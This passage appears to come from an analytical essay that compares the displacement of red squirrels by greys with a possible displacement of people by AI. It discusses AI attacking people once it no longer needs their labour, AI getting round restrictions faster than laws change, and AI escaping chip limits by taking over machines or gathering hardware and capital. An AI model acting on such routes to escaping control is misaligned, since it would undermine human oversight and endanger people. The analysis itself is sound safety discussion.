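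The third omission is deliberate killing. A predator that lives on a single prey species usually declines as that prey becomes rare, which gives the survivors some relief, but a predator with another source of food does not. Twining and colleagues describe how American mink in Scotland wipe out water voles wherever rabbits are common, because the rabbits keep the mink fed, so the voles persist only far from rabbits. An AI population that attacked people would similarly weaken itself as they became fewer if it still needed their labour, but not if it could maintain its own power stations and factories.

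### Which of these apply to people and AI?

People cannot count on several of the things that saved red squirrels. AI has no established predator to keep it in check. Rival AI systems might restrain one another, but they might also harm the people they happened to protect, just as martens can harm red squirrels. Distance offers little protection from software, though people could still find refuge on land that suits them better than machines.

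Evolutionary rescue favours AI because, with 25 to 120 AI generations to each human one, any genetic change in people would come far too late. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes three ways for AI systems to adapt: selection among existing variants, improvements that later models inherit, and searches that the AI agents direct themselves. If people tried to restrict AI, it could therefore have many chances to get round the restriction within one human generation.

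Comparing the generation times of humans and AI is a poor guide to how quickly people could respond, because people adapt mainly by learning, which does not require a new generation. They can change jobs, rewrite laws or revive old skills within a few years, although AI may still change faster than legislatures can change laws.

AI's advantage could also fade, for instance if AI quickly took over the work that suits it best and then moved on to harder tasks. But AI has been improving so far, so there is no good reason to assume that its advantage will fade in time to protect people.

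The biggest difference from the squirrels is that people can foresee their own decline and act on it. As long as they hold the hardware, they also control the conditions under which AI multiplies, much as breeders do with livestock. If the AI population doubled every month, people could keep it constant by shutting down instances only if they found and stopped half of them every month. If they stopped adding chips instead, growth would end once the existing chips were full, without anyone having to find instances. Limiting chips works only if AI cannot build them itself or take over other people's machines.

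Foreseeing replacement is not enough to prevent it. People in Britain have known for decades that grey squirrels displace red squirrels, and greys still outnumber reds by more than nine to one. Controlling AI could be harder politically, because the people who own the hardware profit when AI spreads, whereas hardly anyone makes money from grey squirrels. A country or company that stopped buying chips would also worry that its competitors would keep buying them.

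People could also give up control without meaning to. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can reward helpful AI instances with data, hardware or capital. People stay in charge of the machines if the reward is data, but rewards of hardware, or of money that can buy it, gradually give the instances the means to grow without permission.
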